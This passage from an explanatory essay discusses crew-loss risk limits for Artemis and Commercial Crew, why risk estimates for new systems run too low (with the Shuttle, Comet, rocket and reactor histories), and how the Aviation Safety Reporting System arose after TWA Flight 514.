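Lunar operations account for about three quarters of the permitted risk. The remaining risk, 1 in 117, has to cover launch, the journey in both directions and re-entry.

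The risk of losing a crew also accumulates over a series of missions. If ten landings each carried a 1 in 30 risk, NASA would have about a 29 per cent chance of losing at least one crew. For ten station flights at 1 in 270, the chance would be less than 4 per cent. NASA has not said it would run ten landings at the initial threshold, and the risk should fall as engineers correct faults. But two landings at that threshold would together carry a risk of about 1 in 15.

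The inspector general compared the Artemis limits with 1 in 10 for Apollo and 1 in 70 for the Shuttle. The comparison is useful, but it mixes different kinds of number:

| Figure | What it describes | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 270 | Commercial Crew, whole mission | Contract requirement |
| 1 in 150 | Commercial Crew, whole mission | Agency threshold |
| 1 in 40 | Artemis, lunar operations | Agency threshold |
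| 1 in 30 | Artemis, whole mission | Agency threshold |
| 1 in 10 | Apollo | Estimate |
| 1 in 70 | Shuttle | Record |
| 1 in 90 | Shuttle at the end of its programme | Estimate |

The Shuttle's figure of 1 in 70 is close to its actual loss rate, because NASA lost two crews in 135 missions. Apollo's 1 in 10 cannot be a count of flights, because all eleven crews that flew came home. The fire that killed three astronauts in 1967 happened during a ground test. Eleven successful flights are too few to show that the estimate was too high.

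The Artemis thresholds are the most risk NASA will tolerate, and the actual risk could be higher or lower. Current estimates put SpaceX's lander within both limits, according to New Space Economy's account of the audit, but SpaceX had not finished designing the vehicle. A landing mission with a risk of exactly 1 in 30 would have about a third of the risk estimated for Apollo and more than twice the risk of a Shuttle flight.

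### No rescue

A space station crew's capsule stays docked as a lifeboat. According to NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017), it should return the crew to Earth within 24 hours of a decision to leave early. Artemis astronauts on the Moon would depend on a single lander to get back to Orion, the capsule waiting in lunar orbit. If the lander cannot take off or cannot dock, "the crew will be lost", according to an audit quoted in Gizmodo's *Musk and Bezos Moon Landers Could Leave Artemis Astronauts Stranded*. Apollo crews had no means of rescue, and Daleo reports in *Watchdog* that NASA had "ruled out" developing one for the early Artemis missions.

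An elevator failure could strand a crew on the lunar surface. SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship, is 171 feet tall, and at the time of the audit an elevator was the crew's only way back to the cabin, 115 feet above the ground. NASA limits a landed vehicle's tilt to 8 degrees, but the ground near the lunar south pole slopes by up to 20 degrees. NASA requires the lander to survive any single failure without catastrophe, so SpaceX was building backup mechanisms into the elevator, and NASA and SpaceX were looking for another way to get the crew inside.

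The inspector general also criticised NASA's crew survival analyses, which cover what astronauts could do after a catastrophic event such as a fire. These usually come too late in the design to do much about the dangers they identify. Tribou, in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*, quotes a further complaint that the analyses leave out how a crew would stay alive after the immediate threat. For example, a crew might put out a fire but run out of oxygen days later in a lander that could not take off.

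NASA and SpaceX had also not resolved a disagreement about whether the lander met the requirement for manual control, and the inspector general thought SpaceX might ask for a waiver to protect its schedule, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). Crew Dragon's exemption is a weak precedent, because the lunar Starship will have no comparable history of cargo flights. Tribou notes that manual control helped the crew of Boeing's Starliner capsule cope with failed thrusters in 2024.

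There are serious arguments against building a rescue system. According to New Space Economy, NASA officials said that a stranded crew would need extra supplies and somewhere safe to wait, and that NASA would need a spare spacecraft it could launch quickly. The benefit might also be small. Suppose a quarter of the fatal failures in lunar operations left the crew alive but stranded, and a rescue would succeed half the time. The system would then prevent one loss in eight, reducing a 1 in 40 risk of losing the crew to about 1 in 46. Better engines or a second way into the cabin might save more lives for the same money.

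But this calculation includes only failures that somebody has thought of. A new lander probably also has several faults that no analysis has identified, and a rescue craft would help the crew if one of those faults made the lander fail. That makes rescue worth more on the first landings than the calculated risk suggests.

NASA agreed to both of the inspector general's recommendations on crew safety. It will extend the survival analyses to cover longer emergencies and review what it learned from the Crew Dragon waiver. Neither recommendation commits NASA to a rescue capability. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* notes that NASA remains responsible for the crew's safety even though private companies design and build the landers.

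### The missing number for Artemis II

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 to take four astronauts around the Moon without landing. NASA published no estimate of the risk to them. It had given such figures in the Shuttle era, and before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 it put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125.

At a briefing in March, John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that NASA had pursued these numbers but "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality". Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that Honeycutt said the numbers involve guesswork and that the rocket had flown only once before. One successful flight cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 20 from one of 1 in 200. A published figure also would not have shown how much of it came from test data and how much from engineers' judgement.

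NASA states its limits as probabilities, so outsiders cannot tell whether a mission is within its limit unless the agency gives an estimate. NASA gave none for Artemis II, but numbers appeared in the news anyway. Honeycutt said that new rockets succeed only about half the time, but that Artemis II was in a much better position. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* put the chance of the mission going exactly to plan at slightly better than a coin toss. That figure is a poor measure of the danger to the crew, since a mission can miss its objectives and still bring everyone home, as Apollo 13 did.

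Honeycutt's reasons count more against publishing a single precise figure than against publishing any figure. NASA could have published a range, along with the assumptions behind it and the faults that worried its engineers most. Readers would still have quoted the worst end, but that number would have been for the right event.

### What astronauts' consent justifies

NASA allows its crews far more risk than regulators allow almost anyone else. A single lunar mission with a 1 in 30 risk of losing the crew carries more than 30 times the yearly risk of death that HSE calls unacceptable for workers. This slightly overstates the difference, because loss of crew also includes disabling injuries and may involve only one person. The gap is wider for bystanders, since US rules for commercial launches, published in the eCFR, limit each member of the public's risk of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million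 per launch. Commercial Crew's limit for the crew during ascent was 2,000 times higher.

Astronauts' consent to this risk is unusually well informed. Orion's heat shield cracked and lost material on Artemis I. NASA flew Artemis II with a similar shield but changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the damage. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that the crew knew about the flaw and that some experts had urged NASA not to fly people with it. The astronauts joined the final readiness review by video link and listened to managers discuss the shield.

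Even so, the astronauts could not check everything themselves. Paul Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, led an independent review of the heat shield. His team of experts needed weeks to understand the problem fully, with help from NASA's engineers (Stahl, 2026, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*). Hill said that astronauts fly because they trust the people sending them. They are therefore consenting partly to how those people make decisions, and their consent means much less if managers hide a disagreement or overstate what they know.

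Consent of this kind can justify a high limit for a mission whose purpose the crew shares, but it doesn't justify skipping a precaution that NASA could easily afford. An astronaut who would accept a 1 in 30 risk to reach the Moon has not agreed to take that risk when a cheap backup would reduce it to 1 in 40. Astronauts also cannot consent on behalf of the taxpayers who fund the programme, or of later crews who would be exposed to its faults.

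### Private passengers

NASA's limits do not cover private customers, even when they fly in the same capsule. A NASA document on certifying commercial vehicles restricts certification to missions carrying NASA or NASA-sponsored crew. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, is responsible for other flights. It licenses commercial launches and re-entries but has no authority over what happens in orbit.

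Since 2004, Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of the people on board. This restriction, which the law calls a learning period, was meant to let a young industry develop without heavy regulation. It was originally set to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* gives the current end date as 1 January 2028.

During this period, the FAA still regulates crew training and qualifications, and operators must tell everyone on board about the risks in writing (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The law also lets the FAA restrict or prohibit a design feature or practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*). Beyond that, the FAA can only offer advice. It updated its voluntary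 guidance, *Recommended Practices for Human Space Flight Occupant Safety* (2023), with lessons from Commercial Crew.

Supporters of the learning period argue that companies should first agree on voluntary standards, which regulators could then adopt. This is reasonable because a capsule that spends months in orbit and a winged craft that briefly reaches space need different rules, and early rules might fit neither. The safety record also gives them some support. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) found that no passenger or government astronaut had died on a commercial mission by May 2025, although a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member and injured another in 2014.

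The FAA said in 2023 that it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework (Congressional Research Service, 2024). More than two decades is a long time to postpone rules while waiting for experience, especially when the main exception applies only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt.

Private passengers are in some ways freer to refuse a flight than astronauts, who may give up years of training or a career by refusing. But passengers know much less about the danger. The Artemis II crew could question the engineers and listen to the final review, while a paying passenger may get only a written warning from the company selling the seat.

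## Estimating risk before first use, and the risks that only operation reveals

Boeing and SpaceX had to show that their capsules met NASA's 1 in 270 limit before either had carried a crew, so engineers had to calculate the risk from what they knew of the designs. For new systems, such calculations have usually been too low, often by a factor of several. They leave out faults that nobody has thought of and give too little weight to some known ones.

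### How engineers calculate the risk

A probabilistic risk assessment lists the ways a system can fail and adds up their probabilities. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describe the usual procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a failed pump or a piece of debris hitting a capsule.
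2. For each of these they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Some paths through the tree end in a loss.
3. For each safeguard they draw a fault tree, which breaks its failure down into smaller failures until they reach ones for which they have data.
4. They multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the paths that end in a loss. The data are uncertain, so the answer is a range.

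In a simplified reactor with invented numbers, one path to core damage starts when the main feedwater pump fails, which happens once a year. The relief valve then opens and has a 1 in 100 chance of sticking open. If it sticks, the operators have a 1 in 100 chance of failing to close the block valve in time. This path would damage the core about once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose a light in the control room makes the open valve look shut, as at Three Mile Island, so the operators miss the problem half the time. The path now damages the core about once in 200 years, fifty times as often as before, although the pump and the valve are just as reliable. An analyst who had not thought about the light would find nothing wrong with the first answer.

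Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that the US government's 1975 reactor risk study estimated the chance of a core going without emergency cooling but did not allow for poor control room instruments. They call a risk "unknown" if it is missing from an assessment and "underappreciated" if analysts assigned it too low a probability.

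A risk estimate for a new spacecraft will almost inevitably leave out some of the ways it can fail. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) compares the problem to calculating road deaths from scratch instead of counting them, which would require a list of every way that drivers can collide. Someone with little experience of driving would leave a lot off that list, and nobody has much experience of a vehicle that has never flown.

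Analysts also have limited time, and they tend to stop refining a model once the estimate looks good enough. When the NRC told every American nuclear plant to look for weaknesses of this sort, it set no official target for core damage, but most plants reported figures well within the target they thought the NRC had in mind. This could happen without cheating, because an analyst whose first estimate is too high has a reason to look for safeguards the model left out, while one whose first estimate is low has little reason to look for accidents it left out.

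Engineers who take failure rates from other equipment, such as a valve in another plant, also assume that the new equipment will be built, tested and maintained to the same standard. Youngblood and Dezfuli still think that a complex, dangerous system needs a probabilistic risk assessment, because it helps engineers to rank the dangers they know about and decide which to reduce first. They object to comparing the total estimated risk with a limit as though the estimate were a measurement.

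### How much testing would be enough

Engineers can show that an engine produces the required thrust by running it, but they would need hundreds of flights to show that a vehicle's risk of loss is below a limit of 1 in 270 per flight. If the probability of loss on each flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a vehicle exactly at the limit, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about 807 flights, so a programme would need that many flights without a loss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its vehicle met the limit. At two flights a year, that would take four centuries. If the programme lost one vehicle, it would need about 1,280 flights in all.

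The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same, but a major redesign makes earlier flights weaker evidence about later ones. Even if all 135 Shuttle missions had ended safely, they would have shown only that the average risk was below about 1 in 45.

Testing is much better at finding large faults. A fault that destroys one flight in five has an 89 per cent chance of causing a loss within ten test flights. Engineers can test a single part thousands of times, but such tests do not show how it will interact with other parts in flight. Benjamin and colleagues note that tests of the whole vehicle could reveal these interactions, but cost too much to repeat often enough to demonstrate a low risk.

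### What testing leaves for operation to reveal

Some faults come from how parts interact, even when each part works on its own. Days before Shuttle flight STS-41D in August 1984, engineers worried that two pieces of software could run at the same moment and upset the timing of commands to release the boosters and fuel tank. They expected the electronics that received the commands to cope, but a hurried test showed that the electronics would not. NASA stopped preparations hours before the launch and fixed the software. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) puts the chance of the error occurring on that flight at 1 in 6. Another error, which could have cut off fuel to the control jets during a rare emergency, was present on 24 missions before a tester found it.

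The real environment can also be harsher than engineers planned for. On the first Shuttle launch, a pressure wave from the boosters' ignition damaged the vehicle's structure and heat protection, according to *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012). Damage from ageing takes longer to appear. Metal cracks, seals harden and wiring wears, and a test that compresses years of use into a few weeks may leave out the heat, damp or rough handling that causes this damage.

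People are even harder to model. An analyst can easily include an operator who forgets a step, but may not imagine one who does something harmful for what seems a good reason, like the operators who cut back the cooling water at Three Mile Island. Designers and launch staff make mistakes of this sort too. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a 0 instead of a 1 in the flight software. Reviewers missed the error, testers ran the software with default values, and staff at the launch site noticed something odd but did not pursue it. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding drew on more than fifty aerospace and other failures and found that human causes like these dominated. Methods based on component failure rates mostly leave out these causes.

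A fault too rare to show up in testing can occur regularly once a technology is widely used. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 flights has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 test flights, but it would occur about ten times a year in an airline industry making a million flights annually. Scaling up the design adds a different risk, because a larger version may behave in ways that the smaller one never did.

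Even a system with a long record can become more dangerous when someone changes it. In the late 1990s, a federal rule required NASA to stop using Freon, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to apply the insulating foam on the Shuttle's external fuel tank. More debris then began to hit the Shuttle during launch. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the change raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80 per cent. The managers who complied with the rule were not trading safety for performance, but the Shuttle's earlier safety record had depended partly on the old foam.

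### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952 and flew about twice as high and twice as fast as earlier airliners. At such heights the cabin must be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside, so the fuselage stretches slightly on every climb and relaxes on every descent. Repeated stretching can crack metal at loads far too small to break it the first time. Engineers had studied this effect, called fatigue, since the 1830s.

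De Havilland did more than the rules required for the Comet's cabin. British regulators required a cabin to be designed for twice its working pressure and tested at 1.33 times, but the company designed for 2.5 times and tested at twice. It pressurised a test fuselage about 30 times to between one and two times working pressure, and then some 2,000 times to slightly above that pressure. In 1953, after regulators proposed more fatigue testing, the company put the same fuselage through another 16,000 cycles before cracks at a window corner ended the test. The Comet was intended to last for 10,000 flights, so the result looked reassuring.

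On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near the island of Elba. The airline stopped flying the type, and de Havilland made modifications "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". These addressed engine fires, vibration of the control surfaces, fatigue in the wings and other risks, but not fatigue in the cabin. Services resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, after only 900 pressurised flights. The two accidents killed 56 people.

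Investigators then submerged a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. Water hardly compresses, so a rupture would not blow the fuselage apart as air would have. This aircraft had made 1,230 flights in service, and its cabin failed at the corner of an escape hatch after another 1,830 cycles in the tank. The total of 3,060 cycles was less than a fifth of what the company's test fuselage had survived. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* also contrasts the fuselage's real fatigue life with the longer one that testing had suggested.

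The earlier test had misled de Havilland because it used a fuselage that had already been through the strength test. The high pressure had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure was released, the surrounding metal squeezed these areas, which made them more resistant to cracking. Aircraft in service had not been through the strength test, so the earlier test overestimated how long their fuselages would last.

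Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017) corrects popular accounts that blame the Comet crashes on square passenger windows or on engineers who knew nothing of fatigue. The Elba aircraft failed at an opening for a radio aerial, and nobody found where the Naples break-up began. The company knew of fatigue and had tested for it, but underestimated the risk. An analyst in 1953 would probably have used the 16,000-cycle test result and put the probability of failure within 1,000 flights close to zero. Even dividing the tested life by four would have allowed 4,000 flights, more than four times as many as the Naples aircraft made.

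An earlier accident had been an ambiguous warning. In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. Investigators blamed the storm or the way the pilot flew in it, and the storm is still the official cause. Fatigue may have had nothing to do with it, but when investigators find an explanation that fits one accident, they may stop looking for a fault that other aircraft share.

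### The Shuttle's risk in hindsight

When the Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Estimates from inside and outside the agency varied enormously:

| Source of the estimate | Risk per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, when flights began | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA engineers, when flights began | About 1 in 100 |
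| Consultants using engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Consultants relying more on failure data, 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first in-house assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's full assessments, 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA's analysts later estimated the risk at earlier points in the vehicle's history. They took the final risk assessment, which drew on thirty years of flights and two accidents, and adjusted it to match the vehicle as it was at each point. They estimated that the risk on the early flights was around 1 in 10.

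Sources differ on the estimated risk of the first shuttle flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper report of NASA's internal study, which gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Orr, citing the conference paper that NASA's analysts published later that year, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. The likeliest explanation is that the 1 in 12 figure accounts for ejection seats, which only the two-person crews of the first four flights had. If the seats would have saved the crew in a quarter of catastrophic accidents, a 1 in 9 chance of such an accident would become a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. Neither source confirms this, and the analysts may instead have revised their model between the two versions. The two figures are much closer to each other than either is to what NASA believed in 1981.

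The reconstruction could be too pessimistic, since its makers knew which parts had failed. Its figures imply between two and three losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA lost one vehicle, on the 25th. But luck could easily account for the difference. If the figures are right, the chance of losing no more than one vehicle in those flights was about 25 per cent.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps rather than falling a little with each flight as engineers learned more. It barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger. Large improvements came only after major events, above all the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which made those dangers plain. On Benjamin and colleagues' reading of the reconstruction, risk fell by about 40 per cent with the redesign after Challenger and by about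 35 per cent with the changes after Columbia. The foam change increased it between those two reductions. Over the whole programme, risk fell almost tenfold.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much of the early risk an assessment would have missed. To imitate an analyst who had not seen either accident, they took the two types of failure that destroyed Challenger and Columbia and gave them the much lower probabilities that analysts assigned to them at the end of the programme. They estimated that the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given before the 25th flight, and about three times before the 87th.

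These multiples depend on a guess about what an analyst would have believed, but some real estimates from the period allow a rough check. The actual risk was about 1 in 10, so the consultants' estimate of 1 in 35 was too low by a factor of three or four, and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of ten. A multiple of five is between the two, but it may still be too small because the method counts only hidden faults that eventually caused an accident. The consultants who made more use of failure data came closest, while those who relied on judgement were wrong by a factor of at least 100.

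NASA's engineers knew before the Challenger accident that cold could make the booster seals fail, and before the Columbia accident that foam could damage the vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues blame overconfidence after a run of successes, along with poor checking of the models. For example, the models of foam damage to the wing had not been tested across the full range of flight conditions.

### New rockets and reactors

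Rockets have failed often enough for analysts to count losses directly. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of the systems had launched at least five times. Counting only the first five launches of each, 21 out of 75 failed, or 28 per cent. The failure rate over all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems was about 7 per cent.

Some of that fourfold difference arises from which rockets stayed in use. Operators keep launching reliable rockets and abandon unreliable ones, so successful designs dominate the long-run average. The Soviet Soyuz family alone made 43 per cent of the launches. But the same families also improved. Soyuz failed in three of its first five launches, but in under 6 per cent overall.

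Inherited technology made a large difference to hidden risk. Benjamin and colleagues put the total risk at about ten times the known risk for the early Soyuz family, which was developed in a great hurry, and at about three times for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket had almost no hidden risk by this measure, because its designers started from the Thor missile and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, so Delta's designers had learned much of what they knew from an earlier programme's failures.

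More recent rockets have failed less often on their early flights. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) counts the first two flights of new American models since 1980, including substantially modified versions of older ones. It leaves out companies with fewer than five earlier successful launches. Of 151 launches, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. For a hypothetical new rocket with several engines, the paper estimates a failure risk of about 1 in 7 on the first flight, falling to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure.

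Benjamin and colleagues found slower progress in the older programmes. In their curves for Soyuz, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle, the total probability of loss halves about every 40 flights while hidden faults account for most of the risk. They attribute the similar pace to a shared policy of fixing each fault as soon as it appeared. For the Shuttle, a smooth curve is at best an average of Hamlin's steps. A programme manager who took the curve literally would expect some improvement by the 20th flight, but the Shuttle had hardly improved by then.

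Nuclear power offers a weaker version of the same comparison. The 1975 study estimated the chance of a core melt at an American reactor at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two came within about 4,000 reactor-years, which suggests an early rate ten times the prediction.

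Three accidents are a small sample, and Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one although more than one reactor melted. If the study had been exactly right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4 per cent, so the record is strong but not overwhelming evidence that it was wrong. Chernobyl was also a Soviet reactor, of a design the American study did not cover. The figure of 1 in 20,000 is also hard to reconcile with the Three Mile Island commission's reading of the same study, that such an accident was to be expected within 400 reactor-years, so how badly the study failed depends partly on which number one takes as its prediction.

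### Learning over forty flights

Suppose that engineers calculate the risk of losing a new vehicle at 1 in 300 per flight, but the true total is three times that, 1 in 100. The hidden part is then 2 in 300, or 1 in 150. Suppose also that flight experience halves the hidden part over 40 flights:

| Risk per flight | At the start | After 40 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 in 300 | 1 in 300 |
| Hidden | 1 in 150 | 1 in 300 |
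| Total | 1 in 100 | 1 in 150 |

After 40 flights the vehicle is a third safer, but the programme has about a 28 per cent chance of having lost at least one vehicle by then. The chance would have been 33 per cent if nobody had learned anything, and about 12 per cent if the original calculation had been right. Learning at this pace therefore removes only a small part of the extra danger during those flights, and most of the benefit goes to the crews who fly later.

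The example assumes that each flight's outcome is independent, that the known risk stays constant, and that the hidden risk falls smoothly without a fatal accident first. It also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. Youngblood and Dezfuli warn that any modification can introduce them, which is one reason they treat a calculated risk as the best a mature system is likely to achieve. If the risk falls in steps after accidents, as it did with the Shuttle, there may be no improvement during the first 40 flights until a loss occurs, and the chance of a loss in those flights goes back to 33 per cent.

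Forty flights without a loss would do little to show which estimate was right. Such a record would occur 88 per cent of the time if the risk was 1 in 300, and 72 per cent if it began at 1 in 100 and fell as described.

### Whether a fixed margin can be justified

If calculated risks are usually too low, the simplest remedy is to multiply them by something. Benjamin and colleagues propose a set of ratios between hidden and known risk, based mostly on the rocket programmes and the Shuttle. The last column applies them to NASA's threshold of 1 in 150 for flights to the space station:

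| Kind of system | Hidden risk as a multiple of known risk | Calculated risk needed to meet 1 in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk levelled off | 0 | 1 in 150 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 1 | 1 in 300 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still ahead | About 2 | 1 in 450 |
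| The same, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety | About 4 | 1 in 750 |
| Extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 | 1 in 1,500 |

By this table, even the calmest new programme needs a calculated risk of 1 in 300 or lower. A capsule that only just met the Commercial Crew contracts' limit of 1 in 270 would not meet this requirement, leaving aside which debris model to use.

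Some margin is better than none, because using none assumes that the analysts have thought of everything. Engineers already keep reserves for weight, cost and schedule. But the ratios run from 0 to 9, and choosing one means judging the organisation as much as the machine. An agency that puts its schedule ahead of safety needs the largest margin but is the least likely to describe itself that way, so an outside reviewer would have to choose the ratio.

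Another problem with using a ratio is that if engineers halve the known risk, the allowance for hidden risk halves too, even if no one has found a hidden fault. Benjamin and colleagues reply that good repairs often protect against more than the fault that prompted them. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from space debris. The researchers concede that a narrow repair has no such effect. Reducing the allowance after such a repair would be wrong, but a company trying to meet a risk limit would have a strong incentive to do it.

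Everett and Dezfuli suggest starting from the other end. Before looking at the calculation, experts state how likely they think the system is to fail from any cause, judging by similar systems. The best launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches, so few experts would believe a figure below 1 in 500 for a new one. If the experts believe the total risk is 30 per cent and the assessment finds 10 per cent, then, treating the two kinds of failure as independent, the hidden part is:

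(0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 22 per cent

In the full method, both figures are ranges, and the experts revise their estimate of the total after considering the assessment and how complete they think it is. Successful flights then count as evidence that large hidden faults are less likely, whereas they barely change an ordinary assessment. This uses the evidence better than a fixed multiple does, but it depends on the experts choosing the right systems for comparison, and a truly new technology may have no comparable systems.

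Youngblood and Dezfuli doubt that sparse data can justify any single starting estimate. They describe trying a range of reasonable estimates to see whether the decision changes. The same test works for margins that allow for underestimated risk. If the threshold is 1 in 150, a vehicle with a calculated risk of 1 in 2,000 passes even if the true risk is ten times higher, and a vehicle at 1 in 100 fails even without a margin. At 1 in 300, the decision depends entirely on the margin, and nobody knows the right margin to within a factor of several.

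A fixed margin is therefore hard to defend as an estimate, but it makes sense as a starting assumption. For a new system built under pressure, the record supports assuming about five times the calculated risk until the company can show good evidence for less, such as a long history with the same parts. Multiplying by five doesn't identify which part will fail. To find that out, Youngblood and Dezfuli would have engineers investigate every surprise in testing and flight, including those that seem harmless, because many faults first appear in a form too mild to cause an accident.

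## Collecting reports of incidents and near misses

Engineers can investigate a surprise only if somebody tells them about it. In late 1974, two airline crews misread the same approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The first crew landed safely and told their company about the mistake, but weeks later the second crew, from a different airline, flew into a mountain.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was diverting to Dulles in cloud. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach when it was 44 miles from the airport at 7,000 feet, and did not give a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to go straight down to 1,800 feet. The side view on the approach chart showed 1,800 feet at a point six miles out and no altitude beyond that. The map on the same chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch the aircraft was flying. The captain noticed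 that figure on the way down but decided the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people aboard died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in October. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies the airline as United. Its crew had also descended to 1,800 feet too early, and realised this only when they reviewed the chart after landing. They reported the mistake through a scheme United had started that January, which let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment.

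United followed up the report with the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would give the clearance closer to the airport and would watch flights on radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. The airline therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent a reminder to its own crews, which TWA's pilots did not receive.

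The industry had no way to pass a warning from one airline to another, which is the lesson usually drawn, but the FAA already had warnings. TWA itself had written to the agency in July 1970 that unclear approach clearances could be disastrous. The FAA promised a study, sent its controllers a notice that December and cancelled it the following June. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a history of the accident, the NTSB's list of contributing factors included the agency's slowness to deal with a problem it had known about for years.

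A national reporting system could have passed United's reminder on to TWA's crews, and that might have been enough to prevent the accident. That same morning, another airline's pilot received a similar clearance, asked the controller for a minimum altitude and landed safely. But a reporting system could not have made the FAA rewrite its procedures.

Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA announced a reporting programme. It promised on the first report form not to discipline anyone involved in an incident reported within five days, except for recklessness, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes and accidents. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA also realised that people would hesitate to trust a scheme run by the agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA,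 which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and members of the public can all file reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the process:

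1. The reporter fills in a form, which takes about half an hour. Many airlines also forward reports that their staff have already filed with the company.
2. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.
3. If the report concerns an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the names still on it.
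4. Otherwise the analysts may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
5. The analysts remove everything else that could identify anyone, and NASA destroys the original.
6. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it. Selected reports go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter.

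NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients do. One alert in 2023 concerned two charts, one for pilots and one for controllers, that differed on the direction of a holding pattern. The FAA office responsible confirmed the discrepancy and arranged a correction. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather.

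The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless it describes a crime or an accident. It can still learn of the same violation from another source, such as a controller, and may then record that the person broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent
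- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The returned slip provides that proof, so NASA can delete the reporter's name and the reporter is still protected. Air traffic controllers have a separate arrangement.

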